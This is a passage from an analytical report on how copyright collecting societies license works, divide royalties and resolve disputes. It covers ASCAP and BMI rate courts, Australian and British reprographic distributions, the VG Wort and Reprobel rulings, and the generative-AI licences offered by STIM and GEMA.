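AI training also appears to be outside what ASCAP can license. The decree bars ASCAP from licensing or negotiating over any right in a composition except public performance, and training involves copying. ASCAP therefore can't be forced to license its members' songs for training, but members also can't use it to bargain over training unless the decree changes. BMI's decree does not expressly deal with rights other than public performance.

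Many songs have co-writers in different societies. In 2016 the Department of Justice took the view that ASCAP and BMI had to license whole songs, because a licence for a fraction would lose the benefits that justified the pool. An appeals court disagreed in BMI's case. If each society licenses only its own share, a user needs permission from all of them. SESAC and other smaller societies are not bound by the decrees that cover ASCAP and BMI, so one of them could in principle block a song even if it represents only one of the co-writers.

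ASCAP's decree also lets a member direct it to restrict performances of a work where this is reasonably necessary to protect the work from indiscriminate use or preserve its value. BMI's licence for political campaigns is more explicit and allows BMI to withdraw a song when the songwriter objects. In 2020, BMI withdrew the Rolling Stones' songs from Donald Trump's campaign. This is close to what a data contributor might want from an AI licence, since it lets a songwriter refuse a particular user because of what that user stands for. It works because a campaign can drop a song from its next rally, whereas a developer would usually have to retrain its model to remove a contributor's data.

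Authors may also have moral rights, which in many countries include the right to be named and to object to distortions of their work that damage their reputation. These rights are personal to the author, and she generally keeps them when a society licenses her work. They are stronger in France and Germany than in the United States. An author might invoke them if a model produced a distorted version of her poem under her name. They would be harder to use against training itself, which may leave no recognisable version of the poem.

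### Conditions on use

Most licences contain few terms about any of this. GEMA's price list for bars and hotels bases fees on the size of the room, the equipment that plays the music and the entry charge. It sets no condition on the kind of business or the message the music accompanies. Users must supply information, mainly so that the society can collect and distribute money. In Germany, for example, the organiser of a live concert must send the society a list of the works performed.

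Enforcement also focuses on payment. In June 2026, ASCAP sued four radio groups, alleging that their 15 stations had played its members' music for several years without paying (Coats, 2026, *Four Radio Groups Face ASCAP Suits Over Unlicensed Music*). The complaint was not about what the stations had done with the songs.

This silence is reasonable for radio, because everyone knows what a station will do with a song and anyone can listen to check. A model trained on the same song might write advertising jingles, run a customer helpline or identify people from their voices, and the developer may not know which when it signs the licence. Smith, the publishers' lawyer, says publishers negotiating directly with a developer try to find out how it will use their content, so that they can compare the deal with their other income. She adds that developers may be reluctant to accept strict limits while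 the market is changing quickly. She also expects collective negotiations to be less flexible than individual ones, because a society has to represent many different members.

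## How the money is divided

Australian schools pay a flat A$13 a year for each student, and in return their teachers can copy as much as they like from books, magazines and websites. The money goes to the Copyright Agency, Australia's reprographic society, and came to A$54 million for 2026, according to its *Annual Licence Fees from Schools* (2026). Schools don't pay for particular works, so the society needs rules to decide who receives what.

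### Costs and other deductions

The society first kept 14.9% (A$8 million) for running costs and 1.5% (A$0.8 million) for a cultural fund, leaving about A$45.1 million to distribute. Rates differ considerably between societies. The table compares figures from the Copyright Agency's *Annual Report for Parliament* (2026) with those from the British writers' society ALCS's *Annual Transparency Report* (2025) and two music societies' publications, PRS for Music's *Annual Report & Financial Statements* and GEMA's *Trend in Distributions*.

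| Society | Year | Paid or allocated | Published cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS for Music (UK, music) | 2025 | £1,070 million | 8.1% |
| GEMA (Germany, music) | 2025 | about €1.10 billion | 14.1% |
| ALCS (UK, writers) | 2024/25 | £47.5 million | 10%, cut to 6% by a rebate |
| Copyright Agency (Australia, text and images) | 2024/25 | A$113 million | 16.5% deducted from most fees; costs were 14.5% of revenue |

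These percentages measure different things. ALCS's costs were 12.7% of its income from rights, but members paid only 6% because investment returns covered much of the rest. ALCS's investments include some money that authors have yet to claim. PRS for Music also subtracts investment income before calculating its 8.1%. Buma's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists management costs of €39.7 million for the Dutch music society, compared with €34.5 million from fees and other income. Financial income of €13.3 million more than covered the difference. Holding members' money for longer can therefore help keep a society's published rate down.

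A society's published rate may also leave out deductions that another society made earlier. The Copyright Licensing Agency keeps 11.6% of the photocopying money it collects for ALCS's writers. Out of every £100, £88.40 reaches ALCS, which then takes its 10% commission, leaving £79.56, or about £83.10 with the rebate. ALCS sends each writer a statement listing the gross sum, the deductions, the source of the money and, if known, the works concerned.

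Users can pay the costs instead. The Mechanical Licensing Collective, or MLC, was set up under a 2018 US law to license songs to streaming services. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, it distributes royalties at no cost to members because the streaming services fund it separately.

Societies also spend money on culture and welfare. The Copyright Agency's fund approved A$1.94 million for 86 projects in 2024–25, including two writing fellowships of A$80,000 each. ALCS makes no fixed deduction for this, but gave £192,295 to writers' organisations. PRS for Music gave its charitable foundation more than £2.7 million, which it says came from income other than royalties. When a society deducts a percentage, the authors whose works people use most contribute the most, and a board or panel then gives the money to projects it considers worthwhile.

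### Pools

The Copyright Agency divides the schools' A$45.1 million into pools before it looks at individual titles. The largest pool, for publications, is 89%, or about A$40.1 million, and goes to publishers and to writers and illustrators with a share in a book. Another 6% goes to a pool for visual artists, 3% to one for writers (mainly of articles and pieces in collections), and 2% to the music society AMCOS.

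The society bases the size of the three smaller pools on past copying and payments. If teachers copied twice as many photographs, the artists' pool would stay at 6% until the society changed the figure. That percentage may matter more to a photographer than how often schools copy her pictures.

### Ways of counting use

Streaming data comes closest to a complete count, because the services log every play. PRS for Music handles tens of trillions of lines of usage data and began paying streaming royalties monthly in 2025. Concert royalties depend on performers reporting what they played, so a songwriter whose band forgets to submit a setlist may not be paid for that concert. PRS received more than 231,000 setlists for 2025, according to Music Business Worldwide's *The UK's PRS for Music paid out $1.41B to songwriters*.

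Nobody logs every photocopy, so reprographic societies have relied on surveys. For books, ALCS uses Copyright Licensing Agency surveys that record how many copies people made and how many pages they copied. A survey is cheap, but it can easily miss a book that only a few schools use. The Copyright Agency keeps an indemnity fund, which stood at A$3.39 million in June 2025, partly for owners who can prove substantial copying that its surveys missed.

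Australian schools stopped taking part in surveys in March 2020, and the society and the schools are still working on a replacement with the help of the country's Copyright Tribunal. For its May 2026 distribution, the society combined survey data from 2019 and early 2020 with teachers' questionnaires, a pilot in seven schools and lists of books that schools were likely to use. These lists included recent textbooks and the 1,000 titles borrowed most under a library scheme. A title on these lists generally received the median weight of titles in the old surveys. This method gets money to books published since the surveys stopped, but a heavily copied textbook may earn no more than an unused one.

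For magazines and journals, the data ALCS receives identifies the publication but not the article, so ALCS asks writers to register their articles and divides the money among those who do, with a separate fund for each subject. When ALCS has no information about titles, its *Distribution Rules* (2024) require equal shares for all eligible members. ALCS also pays "MemberShare" equally to every eligible writer in a given sector and location, according to its *Article Guidelines* (2026).

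None of these methods would fit AI training well. A developer could log every file it copied, but if it used each file once, a novel and a shopping list would count equally. Paying by length would favour the novel, but it would also favour long, worthless documents. Estimating how much each work influenced a model's output is a separate technical problem.

### One fee, three works

Suppose a society collects €1,000,000 and keeps 15% for costs, leaving €850,000 for three works. Listeners played the first 6,000 times, the second 3,000 times and the third 1,000 times. If the society divides the money by number of plays, each play earns €85.

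| Rule | Work with 6,000 plays | Work with 3,000 plays | Work with 1,000 plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| By plays | €510,000 | €255,000 | €85,000 |
| By plays, with the least-played work's counting triple | €425,000 | €212,500 | €212,500 |
| Half by plays, half equally | €396,667 | €269,167 | €184,167 |
| Equal share per work | €283,333 | €283,333 | €283,333 |

Compared with payment by plays, equal shares would give the most popular work €226,667 less and the least popular €198,333 more. The middle work would gain €28,333, because it has 30% of the plays and would get a third of the money. With one vote per work, equal shares would win by two to one. If votes were allocated by income under the existing rule, the owner of the most popular work would have 60% of them and could keep payment by plays.

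Surveys would make payments depend partly on luck. A random sample of ten plays would miss the least popular work about 35% of the time, and its owner would get nothing. She would get the correct €85,000 if the work appeared once and €170,000 if it appeared twice. These errors even out over many years, but a textbook may be in use for only a few.

Payment by analogy would overpay her. If the society had no data on her work and assigned it the median of the other two, 4,500 plays, she would receive €283,333. The other owners would get €377,778 and €188,889, and both would lose money because the society had overestimated her plays.

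Each rule can also be cheated in a different way. Under equal shares, she could split her work in two and collect €425,000, half of the total. Under payment by plays, she could pay for 2,000 fake plays and raise her income from €85,000 to €212,500. The night-time television scheme at Spain's SGAE was a version of this second method.

### Finding the owners and splitting their share

A society needs more than a complete log of plays to know whom to pay. When a streaming service reports that someone played a recording, the MLC has to work out which song it was and who owns each share. In April 2026 it could match just over 83% of a monthly pool of $81.9 million on the first attempt, according to The MLC's *April 2026 Royalty Distribution Recap* (2026). It tries again as owners register more songs, and The MLC's *March 2026 Member Newsletter* (2026) puts the overall rate at nearly 92%. Disputes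 account for little of the remainder. The MLC's *May 2026 Royalty Distribution Recap* (2026) lists $12.9 million waiting for a match, $5.2 million waiting for someone to claim a share, and $1.1 million in dispute or on hold.

Once the society knows the work, it has to divide the payment among the people who contributed to it. ALCS uses fixed percentages. An editor gets 30% of the authors' money for a book and a translator gets 50%. If a translation also has an editor, the translator gets 40% and the original author and the editor get 30% each. These percentages exclude publishers, because the Copyright Licensing Agency pays their society separately.

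In Australia, the split between author and publisher depends on their contract. The Copyright Agency had registered shares for 12,894 titles in 2024–25. Writers and illustrators received half for 29% of these titles and less than half for another 46%. They received everything for the 15% whose rights had returned to them.

An author whose share is not registered has to rely on her publisher to pass the money on. In the schools distribution for 2024–25, the society allocated about A$16.7 million to books with registered shares and A$22.5 million to books without them. It does not know how much of the second amount reached writers. Of the A$113 million it allocated in total, 19% (A$21.5 million) went directly to writers and artists. Many of the others who wrote the material were publishers' employees or had sold their rights for a fee, but a society that pays data contributors through intermediaries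 may also know little about how much of the money reaches them. Authors elsewhere have gone to court over publishers' shares.

Money also crosses borders. ASCAP received $474 million from abroad in 2025, almost a quarter of its revenue, according to Hypebot. Fees for photocopying in Britain reach Australian authors through ALCS and its Australian counterpart, the Copyright Agency. Twice a year, ALCS sends the Copyright Agency a list of authors it believes to be Australian, according to the agency's *Licence Fees from Authors Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS)* (2026). The agency removes anyone it knows is not registered for tax in Australia, and ALCS then pays it a lump sum with data on how much each author is owed. If all three societies took their usual deductions, an Australian author would receive about £65, before tax, of £100 collected by the Copyright Licensing Agency.

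### How unequal payouts are

Finland's music society, Teosto (2026), is unusual in publishing a median payment. In March 2026 it paid €7.6 million to more than 7,200 domestic and direct members, both authors and publishers. The mean payment was roughly €1,050, but the median music author paid that quarter received about €93. The mean includes publishers, some of which earn a great deal, and the median does not, so comparing the two exaggerates the gap between authors.

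Most societies publish only totals, from which readers can calculate a mean payment. ALCS paid more than £35 million to over 111,000 writers in March 2025, according to its *Review of the Year 2024-2025* (2025). The mean was about £315. ALCS also discloses what it pays its directors as writers. Of the eleven writers who served as directors during the year, nine received between £100 and £1,000 and the other two between £1,000 and £5,000.

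Average payments are higher where publishers are among the recipients. Maher's *Collective Licensing Wants to Help Publishers Scrape Back Revenue From AI Companies* reports that the British publishers' society pays about £50 million a year to 4,500 members, an average of just over £10,000. Those members range from Springer Nature to small specialist presses, so few of them receive close to the average. Spain's SGAE paid €360 million to 97,415 members in 2025, an average of about €3,700, according to CISAC's *SGAE distributed 360 million euros among over 97,000 members in 2025*.

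PRS for Music made its largest monthly payment in December 2025, when £274.9 million went to some 51,500 members, an average of about £5,300. It represents more than 190,000 people and companies, so nearly three-quarters of them received nothing that month, though some will have been paid in other months. The 4,541 songwriters and composers who earned royalties for the first time in 2025 received about £430 each.

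Unequal payouts are what one would expect from payment by use, since audiences concentrate on a small number of works.

### Money nobody claims

Some money never reaches the person who earned it. The Copyright Agency generally holds unpaid sums for at least four years if they come from statutory licences and for one year otherwise. In 2024–25 it stopped holding A$2.38 million for the original owners. For about half of this (A$1.18 million), it knew the work but not the owner, and another A$0.95 million belonged to members who had not claimed it. Searching for owners does help, and that year 208 people, mostly authors, joined after the society contacted them about more than A$300,000 it was holding.

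If ALCS cannot identify an author, it waits three years and then divides the money equally among eligible members. It lets writers look up unpaid works online, because finding a writer can cost more than the writer is owed. The amounts are much larger in American streaming, where the services handed the MLC $397 million in unmatched royalties in 2021. Five years later the MLC had matched and paid $229 million, or 58%, according to its *February 2026 Member Newsletter* (2026).

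From 2013 Australia's Copyright Agency put unclaimed payments into a "Future Fund". The country's law reform commission was proposing an American-style fair use exception and an end to the schools' statutory licence, and the agency's board feared a repeat of events in Canada, where schools and universities had stopped renewing their licences. The fund took in A$15.65 million over three years, A$10.32 million of it from unclaimed payments and the rest from interest.

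The newspaper group Fairfax reported in 2017 that the fund's money came from works whose owners no one could trace. The society confirmed that the fund was for advocacy and legal cases if the law changed, according to Books+Publishing's *Copyright Agency confirms fund for advocacy, legal cases* (2017). Its chief executive defended the decision to members in *Future Fund changes* (Suckling, 2018), writing that authors' and publishers' income from this source had fallen by 80% in Canada. He also announced that the board would lower the fund's ceiling from A$15 million to A$12 million.

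By June 2025 the society had spent only A$0.38 million of the fund on public awareness and advocacy. It had spent A$6.58 million on cases before the Copyright Tribunal, which can settle licence terms and how users must report copying. The rest of the spending went on computer systems, help for creators during the pandemic and running costs. A$6.56 million remained in the fund.

There is a reasonable case for the fund, because untraced authors would also have lost income if schools had stopped paying. But those authors had no vote on the fund, and some may have been happy to let schools copy their work for free. Schools might also object that some of the money they paid for copyright financed opposition to a law they would have welcomed. Since July 2022 the society has put unclaimed money back into its distributions.

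A society for AI training would probably have far more unclaimed money than existing societies, since many contributors would be anonymous or owed a few cents. Whoever controlled that money could have a large budget for lobbying, which could give contributors influence over AI that a licence doesn't. The Copyright Agency, for example, is campaigning for a law to compensate Australians whose works developers have used to train AI abroad. Members would need a vote on how to spend the money, and someone would have to represent contributors who had not been found.

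### Distribution rules as government

A society's distribution rules resemble a tax system in that they bind every member, move money from some members to others and reward some kinds of work more than others. ALCS's board can change the distribution rules only if members approve at a general meeting, and members have amended them seven times since adopting them in 2004. At the Copyright Agency, the board oversees distribution policy, although the Copyright Tribunal can review how the agency divides money from statutory licences.

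Changes that look administrative can favour some groups over others. In 2026 the Copyright Agency moved unclaimed money from the schools licence into its pools for writers and artists. If the money had stayed in the main distribution, 89% would have gone to the publications pool, much of which goes to publishers. Deduction rates can also favour some groups. The agency deducts 8.5% from media-monitoring fees, which mainly benefit newspapers, and 16.5% from most other fees, whereas ALCS charges one rate for everything.

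The rules also determine whose contributions count. In 2025 PRS for Music announced that it would represent only music and lyrics by human authors, so a song written entirely by a machine earns no royalties there. Members' incomes depend on such decisions, so they fight over them, as some of ASCAP's songwriters did in 2001.

Members have more control over how the money is divided than over licence conditions, because they do not need the licensee's consent to change the division. A radio station pays the same fee whether the society pays more for hits or for string quartets. Similarly, changing the division would not oblige an AI developer to do anything differently, but it could affect what contributors produce for the next model. If a society paid forum users by the word, they would have a reason to write longer posts, and those who wrote the most would benefit from keeping the rule.

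## How disputes are resolved

When a society and a user cannot agree on a fee, a court or tribunal can set one. Authors who think their society has paid their money to someone else can complain to the society or sue it. Public authorities can intervene if a society breaks the rules. These routes are usually used for disputes about money.

### Asking a tribunal to set the fee

In the United States, federal judges in New York act as rate courts for ASCAP and BMI under the two consent decrees. Britain has a Copyright Tribunal, and Germany has an arbitration board at its Patent and Trade Mark Office. These bodies exist mainly to stop a society that controls most of a market from charging whatever it likes.

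| | US rate courts | UK Copyright Tribunal | German arbitration board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Society or user, once talks fail | Users and their associations; a society cannot normally start the first case | Society or user |
| Use during the case | Allowed from the written request | An expiring licence continues if the user applies in time | Allowed if the user pays the accepted sum and secures the rest |
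| Main evidence | Comparable deals | Terms given to others in similar circumstances | The user's financial benefit; existing collective agreements |
| Result | A binding fee, open to appeal | A binding order, open to appeal on points of law | A proposal that usually binds both sides unless one objects within a month; courts decide after that |

A user in the United States has little reason to settle a fee dispute quickly. Under BMI's decree, an applicant may play the whole repertoire without paying until one side asks the court for an interim fee. The final fee applies from the date of the request, so the user may owe the difference, but not necessarily with interest.

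### What counts as a fair price

An American rate court tries to find the price that a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree on. It compares the proposed fee with existing deals, called benchmarks. For each benchmark, the judge asks whether the parties, the rights and the economic circumstances were similar, and whether there was enough competition for the price to be a useful guide. The society has to prove that its proposed fee is reasonable. If it fails, the judge sets a fee based on all the evidence.

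In *Broadcast Music, Inc. v. North American Concert Promoters Association* (2026), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, explains why it is difficult to set a price for a music licence. Competition normally pushes a price towards the cost of supplying one more customer. Letting one more customer play a song costs almost nothing, so the competitive price would be about zero and songwriters would earn nothing. Both sides in the case also had market power, and economic theory predicts a range of possible prices in that situation, not a single one. Courts therefore start from earlier agreements between the parties or others like them, and adjust the price if circumstances have changed.

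### Two rulings on Pandora

Pandora was the largest internet radio service in the United States when it went to court with ASCAP and BMI. Its listeners could influence what a station played by rating songs but could not choose specific songs. Ordinary radio stations paid ASCAP and BMI 1.70% of revenue, and Pandora wanted to pay about the same.

ASCAP asked for 1.85% of Pandora's revenue for 2011 and 2012, 2.5% for 2013, and 3% for 2014 and 2015. In 2014 Judge Denise Cote set the rate at 1.85% for all five years, and the Second Circuit's *Pandora Media, Inc. v. American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers* (2015) upheld her decision. ASCAP had relied on higher rates in deals that Sony and Universal made directly with Pandora after trying to withdraw their digital rights from the society. Cote gave these deals little weight. Sony had refused to give Pandora a list of its songs, so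 Pandora could not remove them. Pandora could close down, risk damages of up to $150,000 for each work, or accept Sony's terms.

Three weeks after the appeal ruling, another judge in the Southern District of New York, Louis Stanton, reached nearly the opposite view in *Broadcast Music, Inc. v. Pandora Media, Inc* (2015). BMI wanted 2.5% for 2013 to 2016, while Pandora argued for between 1.70% and 1.85%. Stanton chose 2.5% and treated the most recent direct deals with Sony and Universal as the best evidence. Sony's rate, adjusted to BMI's share of the music, had risen from 2.25% to 5.85% in a year.

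Stanton also looked at later deals and a chain of internal emails from December 2013, in which Pandora's executives discussed playing Universal's songs until they had used up a guaranteed payment of $5 million, and then stopping. They also considered removing the songs of a smaller publisher, BMG, partly to show that they could. None of the executives mentioned a fear of infringing copyright. Stanton concluded that Pandora had paid the higher rates mainly because it needed the songs.

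On annual revenue of $600 million, roughly what Pandora earned in 2014, the ASCAP rate would produce $11.1 million and the BMI rate $15 million before any deductions. The two societies had repertoires of similar size, so most of the difference came from which deals each judge trusted.

Pandora signed seven direct licences with publishers between March 2012 and July 2014, and the terms became public only through the litigation, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Revealed*. The evidence also included a statement by Pandora's former chief executive that the service could survive without Sony's catalogue, but not without both Sony's and EMI's. Such evidence would help a society judge how much of its repertoire an AI developer could do without, but the society is unlikely to see any unless a court orders its disclosure.

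### Twelve years of concerts

BMI ended its licence with the main association of American concert promoters at the end of 2013. The promoters had been paying 0.3% of ticket sales at smaller venues and 0.15% at larger ones, or about 0.21% overall. The parties agreed to keep using these rates while they negotiated, and BMI went to court in 2018.

For 2018 to 2022, BMI asked concert promoters for 0.8% of a revenue base that included service fees, VIP packages and sponsorship as well as the tickets' face value. The promoters offered between 0.21% and 0.275% of face value. In 2023, after a five-week trial, Judge Stanton set the rate at 0.5% and accepted most of BMI's wider base but excluded sponsorship.

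In February 2026 the Second Circuit overturned this for two main reasons. It objected to the wider base because every American deal in evidence used face value, and promoters lacked some of the figures needed to calculate any other base. It also thought Stanton had given too much weight to deals made by SESAC and GMR, two small societies without consent decrees, and had wrongly included deals with promoters outside the association.

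That left four comparable rates, 0.21%, 0.27%, 0.40% and 0.63%, and the court had doubts about the last. Their average is 0.38%. If BMI's and ASCAP's own deals count double, the average is 0.33%, or 33 cents on a $100 ticket. The appeals court sent the case back for Stanton to choose a rate and explain it.

BMI (2026) disagreed with much of the decision but welcomed the court's acceptance that free-market rates can be considered. In August BMI asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and the promoters' lawyer, Gass (2026), waived the promoters' right to respond. The appeal ruling left the licence fee for 2014 concerts undecided, and more than twelve years have passed since the old licence ended, long enough for a developer to train several generations of models.

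### Authors against publishers' shares

The leading European case on how societies divide money began in 2010, when Hewlett-Packard sued Reprobel, the Belgian society that collected a levy on copying equipment. Many EU countries allow some copying without permission and use such a levy to compensate authors. Reprobel wanted €49.20 from Hewlett-Packard for each multifunction printer. Belgian law gave half of the levy to publishers.

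In November 2015 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a country could not divide the compensation in this way if publishers had no duty to let authors benefit from it, even indirectly. The compensation was for harm to the owners of the right to make copies, and EU law did not list publishers among them. The ruling helped authors, although the company had brought the case to reduce what it paid.

In Germany, the academic author Martin Vogel sued VG Wort, the society for writers and publishers, with which he had a contract. VG Wort paid publishers a fixed share of the income, usually half for academic works and 30% for fiction, without checking whether the author had assigned them any rights. In April 2016 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that the society could pay only those who held the rights. Publishers could receive a share if authors had transferred their claims to them, but not merely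 because they were publishers.

VG Wort then had to reclaim the publishers' shares for 2012 to 2015, estimated at the time to total around €100 million. Its members rejected an initial repayment plan in September 2016, when one professional group fell short of the required two-thirds majority. They approved another plan in November. Authors could choose to let their publishers keep the money.

Legislators soon gave publishers much of what they had lost. Belgium created a separate payment for them. In December 2016 Germany let authors agree, after publication, to share the money with publishers. In 2019 the EU allowed member states to give publishers a share if an author had transferred or licensed rights to them. Germany did so in 2021, but the author gets at least two-thirds unless the society decides otherwise. Of every €100 available for distribution, an academic author would have received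 €50 under VG Wort's old rule, €100 under the 2016 judgment if she had assigned nothing, and normally at least €66.67 since 2021.

Vogel's case is encouraging for data contributors in one respect, because a single writer overturned a distribution rule that his society had applied for years, and he did not need the support of a majority of its members. But he could do so only because the law already established whom the money belonged to. A contributor who objected to a society's decision to license a military AI developer would need a similar legal right.

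Disputes over dividing money can also last a long time when a public body divides it. The Copyright Royalty Board is a panel of three American judges that handles statutory licences. In September 2026 an appeals court threw out the board's division of cable television payments from 2014 to 2017, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Says Copyright Board Must Explain Allocations*. The court faulted the final step of the board's calculation.

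### Complaints and mediation

Few authors can afford a case like Vogel's. The EU's 2014 directive requires every society to have an effective and timely procedure for complaints about matters such as mandates, membership, withdrawal of rights, deductions and payments. The society must answer each complaint in writing and give reasons if it rejects one.

The society judges these complaints itself, at least at first. Member states may offer independent mediation or another way to avoid court, but the directive requires this only for certain disputes about online music licences that cover several countries. Member states must allow disputes with users over licence terms to go to a court or another independent body with expertise in intellectual property.

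A writer can challenge a missing payment fairly easily. But if she complains that the society licensed an AI developer on weak conditions, the society has to reply only if the complaint falls within the procedure. Even then, it could answer that the board had the authority to sign.

### What supervisors can order

The directive also requires each member state to appoint an authority to supervise societies. Members, users and others must be able to report suspected breaches to the authority, which must have the power to impose effective sanctions. The German Patent and Trade Mark Office can demand documents, send representatives to general assemblies and supervisory board meetings, and order a society to meet its legal duties. For serious or repeated breaches, the office can withdraw a society's authorisation or stop the society from operating. In Britain, the government can fine a society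 up to £50,000.

Greece used its powers against AEPI, then the country's main music society. In 2017 auditors reported that AEPI had not passed on tens of millions of euros to rightsholders. The culture ministry installed a temporary commissioner, and in 2018 it revoked the society's licence. A special unit of the state copyright organisation then took over the licensing for a time. The intervention protected songwriters from a badly run society, but it also left the state in charge of licensing their music.

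Supervisors check whether societies follow the law and their own statutes. They could intervene if a board ignored a members' vote that the statutes made binding. They have no general mandate to decide which AI uses members should accept, and their authority over the society does not extend to a developer that breaks a licence condition.

### Would a tribunal help people whose work trains AI?

A tribunal would let a small society challenge a large developer without first winning a long negotiation. It would also stop owners from holding out for an excessive price when a user cannot do without their works. But a tribunal that can impose a licence on owners takes away their power to refuse. Kaufman, who works for the Copyright Clearance Center and so has an interest in voluntary licensing, argues in *2024 Symposium of the Kernochan Center for Law, Media and the Arts* (2025) that training generally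 requires an author's express and voluntary consent.

Existing tribunals also treat the society as the more powerful party. American judges put the burden of proof on it, and British law is designed for users to bring the first case. Concert promoters and broadcasters may well need this protection, but an AI company worth hundreds of billions of dollars does not need it against a society of illustrators. The illustrators would need a right to bring a case themselves.

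Prices would also be hard to set because there are few AI licences, most are secret, and many would fail the test of comparability. Reddit's deals, for example, cover access to posts, not the copyright in them. A settlement signed under threat of a lawsuit may reflect the developer's fear of damages more than the value of the works. Pandora argued this about its deal with Sony. A tribunal could order developers to disclose their contracts, but the first few it saw would strongly influence later prices.

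Courts have also ruled on some matters other than price. When the Second Circuit upheld Judge Cote's decision in 2015, it rejected the publishers' attempt to withhold songs from streaming services alone. In 2017 it decided the dispute over licensing co-written songs in BMI's favour, and *Second Circuit's BMI Decision Commendably Overturns the Justice Department's Interference* (Truth on the Market, 2017) praised the result. In ASCAP's dispute with Yahoo and RealNetworks, before considering the fee, Judge Walker had to decide whether downloading a song counted as performing it in public, and he held that it did not. A tribunal for AI might similarly have to decide whether training needs a licence at all.

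In Britain, universities persuaded the Copyright Tribunal in 2001 to include course packs, the bound sets of readings they give students, in their general copying licence. Australia's tribunal can decide how schools report what they copy. All these rulings concern which works and uses a licence covers or what information a user must supply, but none limits how a licensee may use what it has made with the works, as a ban on using an AI model for surveillance would.

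The Second Circuit's concert ruling would make such a ban harder to win in an American rate court. The Second Circuit said that where an industry has settled on the other terms of a licence, the rate court should normally decide only the price. It relied on contract theory, which holds that parties choose the terms that create the most total value and then use the price to divide it.

Suppose a ban on surveillance would cost a developer €2 million in lost sales, and a society's members would accept €500,000 to give it up. By this reasoning, the licence should omit the ban and the developer should pay more for the licence, because both sides could then be better off. That may be sensible for a dispute about how to count VIP tickets, but it leaves out the people under surveillance, who are not parties to the licence, and any members who would refuse money.

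Under British law, when a licence concerns a recording or broadcast of an event, the Copyright Tribunal must consider conditions set by the event's promoter. It cannot call a refusal unreasonable if granting the licence would have broken those conditions, though it may disregard conditions about fees. Legislators could adapt this rule for AI by requiring a tribunal to respect limits that members had approved by vote, while still letting it set the price.

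Such a tribunal would need different powers from a rate court. Developers would have to keep contested works out of a training run until the tribunal had decided. The tribunal would also need to act within weeks and be able to order a developer to stop offering a model for a prohibited purpose.

The evidence would also be different. A judge can compare two royalty rates, but to tell whether a developer has broken a condition, she would need training records, customer contracts, tests of the model and independent technical experts. Developers would object to revealing trade secrets, so some of this evidence would have to stay confidential.

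The hardest choice might be who can bring a case. Only BMI and the promoters were parties to the concert dispute, while ASCAP, music publishers and broadcasters submitted written arguments. Songwriters had no separate say. If the society alone could enforce a ban on surveillance, its board might ignore a breach to protect next year's fee. The law could let a minimum number of members bring a case when the board refuses, and let a representative body act for contributors who belong to no society.

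## The licences collecting societies now offer AI developers

Collecting societies began offering licences for generative AI in 2024. Music societies license training and the songs that a model produces. Reprographic societies license training on text and, separately, the use of articles in prompts at work. Some of these licences set conditions on the licensee's conduct, which the price lists for cafés and radio stations mostly do not. Few AI developers are known to have signed any of these licences.

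### STIM's conditions

STIM launched its licence in September 2025. Songfox, a Stockholm startup whose users make covers and AI-generated songs, was the first company to take it. According to STIM's *License for AI services*, a developer may analyse the structures, patterns and metadata of the licensed works to train a model. The developer's users can then generate music, for instance through a subscription, and the licence may also let them release it on streaming services.

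A recorded song has two copyrights, one in the composition and one in the recording. STIM normally licenses only compositions and expects developers to get permission for recordings elsewhere, usually from record labels. But the first version of the AI licence also includes recordings from a selected catalogue.

A developer that wants to retrain its model as a new version or train it further needs a new licence. This is the most valuable condition for contributors because STIM can change the terms or refuse, and dissatisfied members can try to withdraw before the new licence is granted. But the published terms do not require the developer to retire the old model if STIM refuses, so the developer could keep selling an ageing product. The terms also do not specify how much further training requires a new licence, so a developer that adjusts its model every week could not tell from them whether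 it needs one.

The developer must use an attribution provider that STIM has approved. The provider estimates which recordings and compositions influenced each generated song, and by how much. STIM receives the results, along with the codes that identify each composition. CISAC names Sureel as the preferred provider and says Sureel's system lets people audit revenues in real time. Those audits are useful only if the estimates are reliable. ArtistDirect's *SOCAN Partners with Musical AI to Secure Songwriter Rights in AI-Generated Music* (2026) reports that SOCAN, the Canadian music society, approved a different provider, Musical AI, in July 2026. SOCAN and Musical AI will also test a system that records which members have opted in to AI uses. Their agreement covers the supply of technology and does not license any AI developer.

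STIM's basic licence does not cover generated music used in large advertising campaigns, television, radio or film. A Songfox user could put a song on a streaming service, but a carmaker that wanted the same song for a national campaign would have to wait for STIM and Songfox to reach a separate agreement. The developer must secure ownership of the generated music in its terms of use, list what users may do with it and forbid everything else. It must also collect payment from third parties that use the music.

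These limits give STIM some control over where the music ends up, although their main purpose may be to let STIM charge more for the most valuable uses. STIM negotiates each exception with the developer. The published terms give individual songwriters no veto, whereas a songwriter or her publisher can normally refuse to let an advertiser use one of her songs.

Two more conditions concern competition with human songwriters. The developer must ensure that its output is classified as AI-generated and does not "erode the royalty pool" that pays for conventional music. Streaming services usually put a share of their revenue into a pool and divide it by plays. Suppose a pool of €1 million covers 100 million plays, so each play earns one cent. If AI songs then add 25 million plays and the pool doesn't grow, each play earns 0.8 cents and the human songwriters lose €200,000.

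A developer can label its songs, but it doesn't control how a streaming service divides revenue, so it is unclear how the developer could keep the second promise on its own. There is already so much AI music that the streaming service Deezer publishes new figures on it almost every month, according to Schwarzkopp (2026) in *Der KI-Round-up*.

STIM has disclosed how it charges AI developers but not how much. Simon Gozzi, its head of business development, said that developers pay a mix of licence fees and revenue shares, and that rightsholders also receive something upfront for training (Desmarais, *Swedish music rights group signs licensing agreement with AI company*). Gozzi would not say whether the agreement includes payment for works that AI companies have already copied.

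### GEMA's 30 per cent

GEMA published its licensing model in September 2024, a year before STIM published its own. GEMA's *Two components* describes one charge for the company that provides an AI service and another for people who later use the music the service generates.

Under GEMA's licence, the provider pays 30% of the net income from its model or system. GEMA counts subscription fees and other revenue from the service, so "net income" seems to mean sales rather than profit. On that reading, a startup that earned €10 million and spent €12 million would still owe €3 million. If GEMA kept 14.1% of the €3 million for its costs, its published rate for 2025, and split the rest equally among its 103,094 members, each would get about €25.

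The 30% rate is much higher than the 8% of ticket sales that GEMA charged for the largest concerts in its 2023 tariff. GEMA justifies it by calling generative AI the most intensive way of using music. The fee covers only compositions. If record labels demanded another 30% for recordings, the developer would owe €6 million of its €10 million before paying for computers or staff.

GEMA adds a minimum fee that depends on how much music the system generates. If the minimum were, for example, one cent per song, a free service that generated 50 million songs would pay €500,000.

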